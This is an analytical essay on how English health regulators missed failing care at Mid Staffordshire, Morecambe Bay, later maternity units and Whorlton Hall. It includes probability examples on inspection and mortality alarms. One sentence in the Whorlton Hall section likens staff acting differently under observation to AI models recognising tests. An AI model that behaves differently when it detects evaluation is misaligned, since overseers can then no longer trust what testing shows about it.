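In April 2007 the trust declared that it met 41 of the 44 standards, including one on whether doctors and nurses kept their skills up to date. The board had changed its answer on that standard from non-compliant to compliant at a meeting in March, and the reason is not clear from the minutes.

In its cross-check, the commission found the trust about as expected on 903 items, better than expected on 61 and worse on 77. The 77 included death rates for five groups of conditions, including lung and digestive diseases, that were "much worse than expected". The commission gave these figures less weight because they were from the previous year. The patient survey also put the trust in the worst fifth in the country on ten important questions. An unusually high number of patients said that doctors and nurses did not wash their hands.

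This was enough to put the trust in the high-risk group. Two assessors from outside the area visited on 18 July. The death rates were among the reasons for the visit, but the assessors did not ask about them. The commission had told them to test standards on these subjects:

- cooperation with other health organisations;
- governance and the management of risk;
- discrimination and bullying;
- a safe and secure environment;
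- the design and upkeep of the buildings.

The trust passed all five. To show that its wards were clean, it produced about 24 documents, including cleaning schedules, policies and an agreement with the patients' forum. The assessors noted that the forum carried out visits but did not mention what it found. Francis saw no sign that they had considered whether the wards were clean.

Heather Wood, who led the commission's later investigation, concluded that the trust had been in "chaos" at the time. She did not blame the assessors, who could hardly fail a trust that supplied the right documents. In October 2008, while her investigation was still under way, she complained in a confidential email to colleagues that the trust had 9 out of 9 for standards of care in the commission's records. She wrote that nobody would have challenged the score without the investigation.

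The visit also made the trust look safer. Under the commission's method, a good result in 2007 meant that the bad indicators already in its database would count for less the following year. These included its warnings about death rates, which the visit had not examined. Discounting warnings after a pass is reasonable only if an unsafe hospital would probably have failed. Suppose an inspector thinks a trust is as likely as not to be unsafe, and safe trusts always pass. If only one in five unsafe trusts would pass, a pass should lower the inspector's estimate of the chance that the trust is unsafe from 50% to about 17%. If nine in ten would pass because the visit covers only paperwork, the estimate should fall only to 47%.

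### Foundation trust status

Mid Staffordshire was meanwhile applying to become a foundation trust. Monitor, a separate regulator that the government had set up in 2004, would decide. Its chair, William Moyes, compared its assessment to the checks a company goes through before joining a stock exchange. Monitor checked whether a trust was legally constituted, locally representative, financially viable and well governed. It left the quality of care to the Healthcare Commission, to avoid duplicating the commission's work. The commission could not make a hospital change anything, so it had to persuade Monitor to act if a foundation trust gave bad care.

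The two regulators had agreed in writing to share information about applicants, but they did not do so in time. On 28 January 2008 Wood wrote to tell the trust that the commission was considering formal action. She did not copy the letter to Monitor because she did not know about the application. Monitor's board approved the application two days later, and Moyes signed the authorisation on 1 February. The commission told Monitor about its concerns on 5 February.

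The commission's local staff had known about the application all along. Hawkins told Francis that nobody had asked for her opinion. Moyes said that Monitor would have suspended the application if it had learned, even a few days before the decision, that an investigation was likely. He accepted that Monitor should have done more to ask. But a call to the local office might not have helped, because the staff there did not know that an investigation was likely.

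### Mortality alerts

From 2007 the commission also received alerts from a research group called the Dr Foster Unit whenever a trust had unusually many deaths after a particular operation or from a particular condition. The first alert about Mid Staffordshire concerned operations on the jejunum, part of the small intestine. Eleven patients had died, compared with 4.9 expected from national figures. The commission's regional office received the alert on 11 July, a week before the visit, which included no questions about deaths.

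A second alert, for aneurysms, followed in August, with 11 deaths against an expected 5.8. The commission's analysts then found further high figures, some of which they could explain. Yeates replied to the first alert that the patients were older and at higher risk, and promised a full report. The commission had to chase the report twice, and received no answer to its letter about the second alert.

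The commission was slow to conclude that something was wrong, partly because its mortality programme was so new. It considered about 85 alerts for trusts across the country, and almost all turned out to have an innocent explanation. In January 2008, apparently for the first time, its staff brought together everything they had on Mid Staffordshire, including the alerts, the patient surveys, the children's review and the critical report of 2002. Nigel Ellis, a senior official, told Francis that he realised how far the trust stood out when staff analysed all its emergency patients together. The staff referred the case to Wood's team.

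### What a mortality ratio can show

A standardised mortality ratio is the number of deaths in a hospital divided by the number expected for its mix of patients, multiplied by 100. The expected number comes from national death rates for similar patients. For the jejunum operations at Stafford, there were 11 deaths against 4.9 expected, giving a ratio of about 224.

A high ratio can arise by chance. If the operations at Stafford had been no riskier than average, the chance of 11 or more deaths would have been about 1 in 100. England had 169 acute and specialist trusts. If they all did a similar number of these operations to the same standard, one or two would probably reach 11 deaths through bad luck alone. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe monitoring more than 200,000 such indicators at once, so false alarms are certain.

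Poor records can also raise the ratio. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 deaths, and 900 would be expected from national rates. Its ratio is 111, and it has 100 "excess" deaths. If its clerks failed to record some of the patients' other illnesses, complete records might raise the expected number to 950. The excess would then fall to 50 without any change in care. A ratio of 100 also does not mean that nobody died needlessly, because the national rates include avoidable deaths.

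Mid Staffordshire and the regional health authority blamed the hospital's high overall ratio on this kind of "coding" error and concentrated on disputing the statistics. Francis thought that they and the commission had missed the point. In his view, the ratio showed a risk that patients were dying avoidably, and only an examination of their care could establish whether they were.

The best-known estimates of the death toll need the same caution. Whitfield reported that the commission's final report had found between 400 and 1,200 excess deaths from 2005 to 2008. But according to Francis, the commission removed its excess-death figures before publishing the report. He found that Kennedy had made this decision himself, without political pressure. Excess deaths are the difference between observed and expected deaths. They don't show which patients better care would have saved, and the number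 of avoidable deaths could be higher or lower.

### The families and the investigation

On 14 February 2008, a committee at the commission agreed that the death rates were serious enough for an investigation but put off a final decision until after a visit. A local campaign, Cure the NHS, had been collecting accounts from patients and relatives. On 16 February, one of its members, Julie Bailey, sent the commission 40 letters and newspaper reports. Ellis said the letters removed any doubt about the decision.

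Francis is not quite consistent about who deserves credit for exposing the harm. In the introduction to his report, he writes that the truth came out mainly because the families persisted, and only partly because of the death rates. In his chapter on the commission, he credits its work on mortality data. The order of events suggests that the mortality alerts first led the commission to consider an investigation. The families could tell it how the hospital had treated its patients, which was not in the statistics.

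Wood made unannounced visits on 28 and 29 February with a surgeon and a director of nursing. In the emergency assessment unit, they found a woman about to fall out of bed, out of sight of the nurses, and had to step in. There were too few nurses. They also found out-of-date injections on a resuscitation trolley that nobody had checked for a long time. On the medical wards, staff had left the doors of several isolation bays open, so infections could spread.

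When the team returned in March, the trust gave a presentation that attributed its death rates to coding. Wood did not accept this. Her team had read the trust's own review of the jejunum cases from the previous September. The reviewers had found that one patient went without necessary heart medication for three days because of an instruction to give nothing by mouth, and they had asked the trust's governance committee to look into it. Wood's team questioned senior staff and found that the committee had never discussed the case. The review was useful here because the team checked whether anyone had acted on it.

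The formal investigation lasted about a year. Wood's team watched staff at work, examined individual cases and heard from patients, families and front-line staff. In May 2008 Wood warned the trust, the health authorities and Monitor that the emergency department was a risk to patients. It had too few doctors and nurses and "an almost complete lack of effective governance". In July she passed on the substance of complaints from more than 100 people.

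Other bodies wanted her to finish sooner. Moyes suggested in July that the commission stop collecting evidence and concentrate on solving the problems. In September he wrote that the investigation's benefits were diminishing and that it was taking up the managers' time. An official at the regional health authority complained that the investigation was "dragging down" the trust's reputation. After seeing extracts from the draft report, the authority accused the commission of "data dredging", which means searching through figures for anything that fits a theory. The authority withdrew the charge after reading the whole report, which the commission published in March 2009.

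Francis rejected the complaints about the length of the investigation. If it had ended early, he thought, the trust would probably have gone on reassuring everyone that it had an action plan. But it troubled him that patients remained at risk while the investigation continued. Monitor could have given the board orders or removed its members, but chose to wait for the final report. The commission assumed that its warnings would be enough to make the bodies with the power to intervene do so, but those bodies assumed it would tell them if they needed to. Wood had considered whether the emergency department should close, but judged that closing it would harm patients more. Francis concluded that someone from outside should at least have been at the hospital to oversee its care, and that the commission had not made the danger clear enough.

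### Regulatory capture or a failed system

Some people suggested to the inquiry that the local team had suffered "regulatory capture", meaning it had become too sympathetic to the organisations it regulated. There is some evidence for this. Hawkins visited the trust regularly and repeatedly accepted Yeates's assurances. Wood, speaking of the commission's regional assessors in general, said that some "did go a bit native", although others took against a trust for no clear reason.

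Francis thought the system was more likely to be at fault. The commission's rules discouraged its local staff from intervening and required them to send what they learned to a central database, where each item became one of hundreds. The commission relied on trusts to fix problems and seldom checked that they had. Hawkins had reported the missing qualifications, the damning audit and the old resuscitation equipment that she saw in September 2006. Her superiors accepted her hygiene report even though it contained nothing about the state of the wards, so she was evidently doing the job as they understood it. The July 2007 visit also counts against capture as the main explanation, because the two assessors had no local ties to the trust and they passed it too.

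A regulator could deal with capture by rotating its staff or sending inspectors the hospital doesn't know, but Francis's recommendations were mostly about what inspectors should do when they arrive. He wanted them to watch care being given, talk to patients and staff, and audit records before they turned to policies and protocols. He also wanted them to start asking questions at a low level of suspicion and to make no favourable assumptions without evidence. If a regulator had reasonable grounds for concern, he thought it should be free to protect patients immediately, before it had proved its case.

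## How several regulators missed the deaths at Morecambe Bay

The maternity unit at Furness General Hospital in Barrow, north-west England, was dangerous for years. By the end of 2009, at least five outside bodies knew about serious incidents there, but in 2010 two regulators approved University Hospitals of Morecambe Bay, the trust that ran the hospital.

The government later asked Bill Kirkup, a former associate medical director at the Department of Health, to investigate. *The Report of the Morecambe Bay Investigation* (Kirkup, 2015) covered January 2004 to June 2013. His panel looked at 233 pregnancies, including every maternal death, stillbirth and newborn death at the trust, and did a full clinical review of the 63 that raised concerns. It found 20 cases of significant or major failures of care at Furness General. Three mothers and 16 babies died in these cases, and the panel expected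 that better care would have saved one of the mothers and 11 of the babies. Such failures were almost four times as frequent at Furness General as at the trust's hospital in Lancaster.

### A unit that investigated itself

Some staff at Furness General lacked basic skills, and its midwives, obstetricians and paediatricians worked together badly. A few dominant midwives pursued natural childbirth "at any cost", as one colleague put it. Midwives classed some high-risk women as low-risk and discouraged doctors from stepping in when a labour went wrong.

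The unit usually investigated its own mistakes. The maternity risk manager decided whether and how to look into an incident, and often did so alone. She was also a senior midwife, a supervisor of midwives and a staff representative, so she could end up investigating a colleague she represented.

In 2004 a baby died after staff mismanaged the labour, and the investigation found little more than poor record-keeping. There were five more serious incidents in 2006 and 2007, and another five in 2008. In October 2008 Prabas Misra, a consultant obstetrician, wrote to the clinical director and copied in the trust's medical director. He compared a recent stillbirth with the 2004 death and warned of further tragedies, but nobody replied. The next month a baby called Joshua Titcombe died of an infection that staff had missed for almost 24 hours.

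Joshua's father, James Titcombe, complained, and the trust's chief executive, Tony Halsall, ordered an external review. The reviewers were the first to identify systemic failings, although they had only clinical records and written statements, which were unreliable. Joshua's observation chart had disappeared, and the midwives' accounts changed. Before the inquest, the risk manager circulated what he called "model answers". There, all the midwives involved said they had not known that a low temperature can be a sign of infection in a newborn. Kirkup regarded this claim as an attempt to conceal the truth, because the fact is basic knowledge and one of the midwives had earlier said that a low temperature would call for a medical assessment.

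### Five incidents judged unconnected

In early 2009 the trust applied to become a foundation trust. Monitor asked the trust to list its current serious incidents, and it declared 12, five of them in maternity at Furness General. Monitor left judgements about clinical quality to the CQC, but its staff thought the five might form a pattern. The CQC had not known about the five, and the regional health authority had known about only some of them. Monitor put the application on hold.

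The CQC's regional office asked the national investigations team to look into the unit. The manager who screened such requests turned this one down in less than three working days, while Monitor was pressing for an answer. She had a list of the incidents with the main causes of death but saw no pattern, and she did not consult a maternity specialist. She was also reassured that the CQC's monitoring of death rates had raised no alarm, that the trust was taking action and that the health ombudsman was considering the Titcombe case. If she had accepted the request, her team would have asked the trust for documents and probably visited with experts.

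The causes looked different. One mother had untreated high blood pressure, another had an amniotic fluid embolism, one baby had an infection, and other babies did not get enough oxygen. Kirkup found the same failures behind them all. Staff did not monitor mothers and babies properly, missed signs that they were getting worse, failed to act and did not tell one another what they knew. The various bodies disagreed about which incident was the fifth.

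### How each body reassured the others

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman considers complaints that the NHS has not resolved. Ann Abraham, the Ombudsman at the time, thought it obvious that Joshua's death reflected systemic failings, and that the CQC was better placed than her office to deal with them. The CQC's regional director, Alan Jefferson, told her deputy that the CQC was watching the trust closely and might limit the trust's registration. Abraham decided on that basis in September 2009 not to investigate.

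The CQC then took her decision as evidence that the trust had solved its problems or was solving them, its director of operations told Kirkup. The CQC and the regional health authority relied on each other in much the same way, as the table shows.

| Body | What it knew | What reassured it |
|---|---|---|
| Regional health authority | The incidents; the trust's promises to improve | The trust said the incidents were unconnected; the CQC registered the trust without conditions |
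| CQC | The incidents; the Titcombe complaint; a critical review of the unit's management | The health authority saw no common cause; the ombudsman did not investigate |
| Ombudsman | The Titcombe complaint, with clear signs of systemic failings | The CQC said it would oversee improvements |
| Monitor | The list of 12 serious incidents | The CQC reported only "minor concerns"; the health authority said action was under way |
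| Department of Health | What the health authority told it | The health authority called the incidents isolated |

Five bodies therefore seemed to agree that the trust was improving, but Kirkup called this "mutual reassurance" that was "based on no substance". None of the five had checked whether the unit had changed. They had relied largely on the trust's own assurances and a superficial reading of the incidents.

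### Registration and foundation trust status in 2010

From April 2010 every NHS provider had to register with the CQC, which could attach conditions to the registration. Morecambe Bay had seemed likely to receive them. In mid-2009 the CQC had rated its risk "red", and according to a note of a call with Jefferson, it was probably the trust in the region that worried him most. That December he was still writing to James Titcombe about poor teamwork in maternity.

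Jefferson then retired, and a new regional head took over in February 2010. The regional office put the trust forward with only minor concerns. The CQC's central panel asked whether the concerns should count as moderate, which would have meant conditions. The regional office replied that the only outstanding problem was a shortage of maternity staff, which the trust was fixing. The CQC had seen the trust's action plan but had no direct evidence that the trust had carried it out. It imposed conditions on 22 of 378 trusts, but not on Morecambe Bay.

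One body's approval then led to the next's. On 12 April the CQC lowered the trust's risk rating to "green", and four days later it told Monitor that it had only minor concerns. Monitor restarted the application. In June CQC inspectors, who did not necessarily have experience of acute hospitals, followed up the staffing problem and found the trust compliant. After Mid Staffordshire, the Department of Health had introduced its own check on applicants' quality of care, but Morecambe Bay did not undergo it because Monitor had deferred the application instead of rejecting it. Monitor made Morecambe Bay a foundation trust on 1 October.

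By then Monitor had begun to look briefly at how applicants managed quality, and Morecambe Bay's result was borderline. David Bennett, who became Monitor's chief executive that year, told Kirkup that Monitor probably approved the application because so many people had already asked about the trust's quality and said it was acceptable.

### The Fielding Report

In mid-2009 Angela Brown, a senior nurse at the regional health authority, rightly asked whether the incidents had a common cause that nobody had investigated. She suggested an outside review under Dame Pauline Fielding, an experienced nurse and manager. But the trust commissioned the review, and Halsall told Fielding not to reinvestigate the incidents.

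Fielding's report nevertheless said that the cluster appeared "coincidental rather than evidence of serious dysfunction". She and her colleagues could only have based this statement on the trust's own brief investigations. The health authority mistook the statement for a finding. Officials repeated it to the health secretary in September 2011 and July 2012.

The rest of the report was critical, especially of teamwork and how the unit managed the quality of its care. The trust had a draft in March 2010, the month before the CQC registered the trust, and the final version in August, before Monitor's decision. It gave the health authority a copy in late October, after Brown had asked repeatedly. The CQC and Monitor did not receive the report until April 2011, when the trust's own board also first saw it. An interim chair who arrived later that year told Kirkup he came across it in a filing cabinet.

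Halsall said the report had got lost among hundreds of documents regulators were requesting. Kirkup concluded, on the balance of probability, that there had been "an element of conscious suppression", though he could not rule out other explanations.

The delay does not excuse the regulators. The CQC knew by January 2010 that the review existed, and Monitor had also heard of it before approving the trust. Kirkup thought the review's report would probably have stopped the foundation trust application, but he was unsure whether it would have led anyone to examine the unit sooner. The health authority kept citing the report as proof that the incidents were unconnected, even after it had a copy. A duty to hand over critical reviews would have helped little unless someone also read them carefully.

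### Supervisors and professional regulators

Midwives also had their own system of supervision, which the regional health authority oversaw. At Furness General the supervisors often came from the same small group as the midwives they investigated. In one case, two supervisors who had been present at the labour decided there was nothing to investigate. Because the system looked independent, it gave false reassurance. The Nursing and Midwifery Council, the national regulator, did not review supervision at the trust until July 2011.

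The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, received 13 complaints between 2007 and 2013 that related to serious clinical problems at the trust. Like the trust, it looked at its cases one at a time, asking whether a particular doctor was fit to practise. A review the council later commissioned found that it had followed its guidelines every time. But the reviewer also found wider causes behind the complaints, including poor communication, poor handovers and missed signs of infection.

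### The inquest, and the CQC's review of itself

The problems became widely known in 2011. The coroner in Newcastle, where Joshua had died after a transfer, had at first seen no need for an inquest, but James Titcombe persisted until the coroner for South and East Cumbria took over the case. That coroner strongly criticised Joshua's care, the missing chart and the midwives' collaboration on their evidence. The police then opened an investigation, and other families came forward. In October, Monitor found the trust in breach of its terms as a foundation trust and sent in maternity specialists from Manchester, who reported serious weaknesses.

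The CQC also reviewed its own handling of the trust. According to the Health Foundation, senior officials allegedly pushed to have the review deleted, which led to talk of a cover-up. The accused officials denied it. In June 2013 the CQC published an independent report by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, which alleged that the CQC had given Monitor and the public false reassurance in 2010.

Kirkup also examined the charge that the CQC had played down its concerns in 2010 to avoid another Mid Staffordshire scandal before a general election. Kay Sheldon, a member of the CQC's board, believed that something like this had happened. Kirkup found little evidence for it and pointed out that placing conditions on a 23rd trust's registration would hardly have made headlines. He blamed a lack of competence, made worse by a wish to believe the trust. The regional head who had recommended registration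 told him that the trust was "very good at telling us what we wanted to hear".

### East Kent, Shrewsbury and Nottingham

In 2015 Kirkup believed that outside bodies, especially the CQC, had become much better at detecting failing services. Three later investigations cast doubt on that, although the outside checks did not fail in the same way each time.

*Reading the signals* (Kirkup, 2022) examines maternity care in East Kent from 2009 to 2020. Kirkup's panel judged that better care could have changed the outcome for 45 of the 65 babies who died. The CQC had rated the trust inadequate in 2014, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had criticised its maternity care in a 2016 review. The board missed at least eight opportunities to act, according to East Kent Hospitals' *One year on from Reading the signals* (2023).

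The Shrewsbury case was more like Morecambe Bay. Donna Ockenden, a midwife who led the inquiry there, reported in 2022 that 201 babies might have survived with better care. The CQC had rated the trust's maternity services good in 2015, and Ockenden concluded that some earlier outside reviews had given false reassurance.

Ockenden's next review, of Nottingham University Hospitals, appeared in June 2026. It covered more than 2,500 family cases, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Ockenden review into maternity services at Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026). Santos (2026), in *Escándalo de maternidad en el Servicio Nacional de Salud británico*, reported at least 520 cases of harm or death between 2012 and 2025, including the deaths of more than 150 babies and six mothers. In over 100 cases the trust never classed significant concerns about care as serious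 incidents, according to Ison Harrison's *Donna Ockenden review highlights systemic maternity care failures at Nottingham University Hospitals*. Monitor had spotted the cluster at Morecambe Bay from that trust's own list of serious incidents, but a similar list from Nottingham would have left these cases out.

The CQC rated Nottingham's maternity services inadequate in 2020. Coates-Walker and Mills (2026) recount in *The Nottingham Ockenden report (2026)* that a regional review followed but lost the families' confidence, and that NHS England replaced it with Ockenden's in 2022. In 2024 the CQC inspected again after maternity staff contacted it directly. It found seven breaches of the rules on safe care, according to the BBC's *Apology over delay to maternity report publication*. The BBC's *Health watchdog criticised by maternity inquiry lead* reported Ockenden's complaint that the CQC had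 still not published its findings nine months later. In March 2026 the service was still rated "requires improvement", according to West Bridgford Wire's *Staffing pressures remain key risk for Nottingham maternity services, says report* (2026).

At East Kent and Nottingham, detection was only part of the problem, because poor ratings did not lead to safe care. Baroness Amos's national review of maternity care recommended an independent commissioner, and the government agreed to appoint one (Morning Star, *Government to appoint national maternity commissioner after report finds repeated failures*, 2026). Barnes was left with "a sense of despair" after a year of talking to affected families (*The Amos review tells us nothing we did not already know*, 2026).

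### Finding a failing unit from its outcomes

Kirkup's first report made 44 recommendations. By contrast, as Blundell (2022) notes in a commentary also titled *Reading the signals*, his second recommended no changes to particular clinical practices. Kirkup wrote that it was "too late to pretend that this is just another one-off, isolated failure". He wanted a national task force to develop measures of outcomes for mothers and babies that were good enough to tell a failing unit from an unlucky one, and every unit would have to use them. A regulator could then notice a unit like Furness General without waiting for its managers to admit a problem.

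The main objection is that deaths in a small unit are too few to show a clear pattern. Suppose a unit delivers 1,000 babies a year and, even with good care, five die around the time of birth on average, with the number varying by chance. To keep false alarms below one a year for every 100 sound units, a regulator would have to set the alarm at 12 deaths. If poor care caused one extra death a year, which is close to what Kirkup found among babies at Furness General, the alarm would go off in only about 2% of years. If poor care doubled the deaths to ten, the alarm would still go off in only about 30% of years. With ten years of pooled data, a similarly strict alarm would have only about a 17% chance of detecting one extra death a year.

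If such an alarm stays silent, that is almost no evidence that the unit is safe. In this example, it would stay silent in more than 99% of years at a sound unit and in 98% of years at the dangerous one. The CQC's investigations manager still gave the lack of a mortality alarm as one of her reasons for turning down the Morecambe Bay case. Kirkup found no sign of trouble in the death rate around birth at Furness General.

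Measures of more common events, such as injuries to babies during labour, would give a regulator more data. But they are easier to manipulate than a count of deaths, because they depend more on how staff diagnose and record what happened. Another option is to have outside specialists examine every death and serious injury, as Kirkup's panel later did. The panel examined 233 pregnancies, or about 25 a year for the whole trust, which is manageable. The specialists would also have to talk to the parents, because the Titcombes' account of Joshua's temperature contradicted the midwives' first account.

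## How abuse at Whorlton Hall was hidden from inspectors

Death counts would not have exposed the abuse at Whorlton Hall, a private hospital in County Durham where the NHS paid for the care of adults with learning disabilities and autism. The CQC had rated the hospital "good" in September 2017, and that rating still stood when Olivia Davies, a reporter for the BBC programme *Panorama*, spent 38 days there posing as a carer. She filmed staff mocking, taunting and threatening patients. The BBC broadcast her footage on 22 May 2019, and the hospital closed.

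Nine carers stood trial. In April 2023 the jury convicted four of ill-treating patients and cleared the other five. In January 2024 the four received suspended prison sentences of six weeks to four months, according to the BBC's *Whorlton Hall*. The judge said the hospital had a "malign culture" and was an "inherently frightening place to live". Two appealed, arguing that some of their actions did not amount to ill-treatment, and lost, according to Follows's *Convicted former Whorlton Hall staff lose appeal*.

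Much of the conduct behind the convictions was brief and verbal. One carer snapped balloons in front of a woman who disliked them, and spoke French to mock another patient's difficulty in communicating. Another threatened to send men to the room of a woman who preferred female carers. A third told a patient to lie on the floor and pretended to drop onto him like a wrestler. Acts like these may leave no injury or entry in a patient's notes, and staff could stop as soon as a stranger walked in.

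### Inspections from 2015 to 2019

The CQC visited often. The table draws on its inspection history, *Cygnet Whorlton Hall*, and on later accounts of the 2015 and 2018 visits.

| Visit | Rating | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | "Requires improvement" in a draft that the CQC never published | Too few staff, too little training, staff not following care plans |
| March 2016 | Good | Kind staff and good morale, but out-of-date emergency equipment |
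| August 2016, after new concerns | No overall rating | A manager gone at short notice; staffing sometimes unsafe; one patient in long-term segregation that the hospital had not recognised as such |
| November 2016 | Requires improvement | Gaps in cleaning and management records; an essential emergency item still missing |
| September 2017 | Good on all five of the CQC's questions | Respectful staff, restraint only as a last resort |
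| March 2018, unannounced, after whistleblowing | Not re-rated | Shifts of up to 24 hours; agency staff without up-to-date training |
| July 2018, unannounced check under the Mental Health Act | Not rated | No issues reported |
| May 2019, after the BBC's warning | Inadequate | 1,348 uses of restraint in a year |

Some of the evidence behind the 2017 rating was weak. The inspectors inferred that staff used restraint only as a last resort from the fact that they had training in calming patients down. They also gave the hospital credit because Danshell, the company then running it, reported no complaints in the past year. But many of the patients would have needed help to make a complaint, and the staff were best placed to help them.

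In March 2018, whistleblowers raised concerns about the hospital's culture as well as its staffing. The breaches inspectors found involved working hours, training and supervision, which are much easier to document than culture. The hospital kept its "good" rating.

Even after the BBC had told the CQC about the abuse, an ordinary inspection found mostly procedural failings. The CQC's *Cygnet Whorlton Hall Quality Report* (2019) records that staff had used restraint nearly four times a day and that two of seven bedrooms contained only a bed, but still describes the care plans as "personalised, holistic and recovery orientated". The police investigation prevented inspectors from speaking to patients or asking staff about the allegations.

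### The unpublished report of 2015

Barry Stanley-Wilkinson led the August 2015 inspection of Whorlton Hall. Patients had accused staff of bullying and inappropriate behaviour, according to HSJ's *Draft CQC report had accused Whorlton Hall staff of 'bullying'*. Between 25 November and 16 December, his draft report went through a peer review, the CQC's report-writing coaches and a manager, according to a list the CQC released in 2019. The CQC then shelved the draft. The Teesdale Mercury's *Failings at Whorlton Hall were kept secret, say MPs* reports that Stanley-Wilkinson warned in writing that "something serious could happen". He later resigned.

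In 2019 the CQC commissioned David Noble to investigate. The BBC's *Whorlton Hall abuse* reports that one of the main reasons he found for the decision not to publish the draft was that the CQC considered it "not of publishable quality" and short of evidence for some findings. Stanley-Wilkinson replied that nobody had asked him for changes or more evidence, and that the draft never reached the panel that should have judged its quality.

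Noble concluded that the CQC was wrong to withhold the report, both before it re-inspected the hospital in 2016 and after it investigated the matter internally. According to the CQC, he also found no evidence that staff were abusing patients in 2015. His seven recommendations covered how the CQC stores inspection notes, what information its inspectors receive about a service, and how it handles complaints from hospitals and warnings from its own staff.

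A regulator has good reason not to publish accusations it cannot support. But if the evidence was thin, the CQC could have sent inspectors back to follow up what the patients had said. Its summary of the March 2016 inspection lists hazards in the grounds, doubtful staffing levels and missing training from the previous August as problems the hospital had dealt with, but does not mention bullying.

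Publishing the report might not have prevented the abuse that Davies filmed more than three years later. Even without publishing it, the CQC inspected the hospital four times in 2016 and 2017 and downgraded it once. Losing the patients' accusations probably mattered more, because later inspectors could have used them to decide what to look for.

### What a closed culture is

After the scandal, the CQC adopted the term "closed culture" for places like Whorlton Hall. Its guidance defines this as "a poor culture that can lead to harm", including abuse. That could describe almost any bad service, but the CQC also lists more specific risk factors. The risk is higher when patients depend on staff for basic needs, cannot leave freely, find it hard to speak up or may stay for years. It is also higher when the building is isolated and has few visitors, managers change often, groups of friends or relatives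 work together, or staff are afraid to raise concerns.

These conditions leave an inspector without people who would normally report harm. Ten NHS bodies from different areas had placed the 13 patients who were at Whorlton Hall in May 2019, according to Durham Safeguarding Adults Partnership's *Safeguarding Adults Review on Whorlton Hall* (2022). A body with only one or two patients in a distant hospital is unlikely to notice a pattern.

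The review also found weaknesses in the national arrangements for protecting such patients. When someone accused staff of abuse, the CQC or the local council usually asked the hospital's owner to investigate first, although there were no national standards for these investigations. Independent advocates, whose job is to help patients speak up, often lacked the skills to work with people who had learning disabilities. The review called this an "illusion of advocacy". Inspectors in May 2019 had noted approvingly that an advocate visited Whorlton Hall weekly and that there were posters about the service.

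Relatives may also have reason to keep quiet. *The detention of young people with learning disabilities and/or autism* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2019) includes evidence from Julie Newcombe, whose son was detained at another hospital for 19 months. She told MPs and peers that hospitals punished parents who spoke out by stopping patients' leave and restricting visits, and that one hospital had threatened to move her son to a secure unit far away.

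### What each method of inspection could reveal

Glynis Murphy, a clinical psychologist, examined why the CQC had missed the abuse. According to the CQC (2020), she found that it had followed its procedures, which suggests that the procedures were inadequate. One of her recommendations was that the CQC use information it already held to draw up a list of "red flags". The CQC's reports on Whorlton Hall contained several: long shifts, reliance on agency staff, the sudden loss of a manager, and a patient in segregation that the hospital had not recognised as such. Each could have an innocent explanation, but together they were a reason to inspect the hospital more closely.

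An announced visit is useful for checking buildings and policies, and it gives inspectors time to arrange meetings with relatives and bring the right specialists. When inspectors visited without notice in May 2019, they could not bring an "expert by experience", someone with personal knowledge of such services, and a stand-in manager could not find the training records of agency staff. But notice also gives a hospital time to make itself look better than it is.

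Unannounced visits prevent most of that preparation. Murphy concluded that more of them could have exposed the abuse sooner, according to HSJ's *Unannounced CQC visits may have exposed Whorlton Hall quicker*. She particularly wanted visits in the evening and at weekends, when inspectors can see different staff. But both CQC visits in 2018 were unannounced, and neither found abuse.

More visits of the same kind would probably not have solved this problem. The BBC reported that official agencies made at least 100 visits in the year before the abuse was exposed. If each visit had an independent 3% chance of uncovering the abuse, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 95%. The visitors may have been unlucky, but more likely they all missed the abuse for the same reason, which was that staff behaved differently in front of them.

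Records could reveal some of the danger. A monthly count of restraints would have shown that staff used force often and increasingly, and rotas showed the 24-hour shifts. But a carer who taunts a patient is unlikely to record it. Murphy's second report found that the CQC had become too concerned with process and sometimes missed unhealthy cultures in places with adequate paperwork, according to Mills & Reeve's *CQC inspections and regulation of Whorlton Hall* (2022).

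Staff can describe what happens when no inspector is present, if they feel safe. Those who take part in abuse will hide it, and their colleagues may be afraid of them. The Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC Releases Independent Review into Whorlton Hall by Prof. Glynis Murphy* reports that Murphy suggested interviewing short-term staff who had left. Former staff can't lose their jobs there, and someone who worked at a hospital only briefly may be less used to how things are done there.

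Murphy reviewed international research and found that much abuse comes to light because patients disclose it. A short conversation on a ward is unlikely to lead someone to disclose abuse if they have little speech, have just met the inspector and will be alone with the same carers that evening. Patients and staff also do not always know what counts as abuse. Murphy wanted longer interviews that used communication aids such as Talking Mats, which let people express a view by arranging pictures. According to the Durham review, patients also needed a lasting relationship with a professional they trusted, which an inspector cannot provide in two days.

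Relatives can notice changes over months, such as new bruises or a growing fear of one carer. But they see little of daily life on the ward, and some patients have no family to visit them.

Covert observation got past the main obstacle because staff thought Davies was a colleague. She also had far more time than an inspector. Suppose staff mistreated someone in front of a colleague on one day in ten. A two-day observer would have a 19% chance of seeing it, and someone there for 38 days would have a 98% chance. These figures hold only if nobody behaves differently around the observer, which is not the case with known inspectors or with tests that AI models can recognise.

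### Objections to covert observation and suspicion

Secret filming intrudes on the people it is meant to protect. Patients at a hospital like Whorlton Hall may need help to wash and dress, and they cannot leave to avoid the camera. Some cannot give informed consent to being filmed. According to the Medical Independent, Murphy accepted that surveillance needed limits and should be the least restrictive option, but argued that the right not to be abused "surely trumps the right to privacy".

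Murphy's argument for surveillance is strongest where there are specific grounds for suspicion and other methods have failed. It is weaker for routine filming, which would intrude on every patient to catch a few abusers. An observer who waits to gather proof may also leave patients at risk. Murphy asked the CQC to develop guidelines on when to use open or hidden surveillance. According to The Independent, the CQC replied that it might do so, but would make no significant change without consulting providers and patients.

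Hospitals and care homes complained instead that the warning signs were too broad. HCR Law's *The CQC's new "Closed Cultures" guidance* (2020) argues that inspectors could use them to find a closed culture almost anywhere. The law firm objected to telling inspectors to stop beginning by "looking for good" where they saw a high risk. It feared that honest providers would face needless scrutiny when they needed support.

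The concern is reasonable, since many good hospitals are short of staff or have recently lost a manager. According to Weightmans' *Spotting a 'closed culture'*, the guidance told inspectors that a risk factor was not proof of abuse. An honest hospital suffers some inconvenience from a closer look, but it may lose its reputation and its patients if inspectors treat a risk factor as proof.

Murphy also proposed that no service should be rated good or outstanding if it often used restraint, seclusion or segregation, or could not show how it supported whistleblowers. This rule would have prevented Whorlton Hall from being rated good in 2019, even without proof of abuse. But it could also penalise hospitals that take the most distressed patients, and give staff a reason not to record restraint.

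### What the CQC changed

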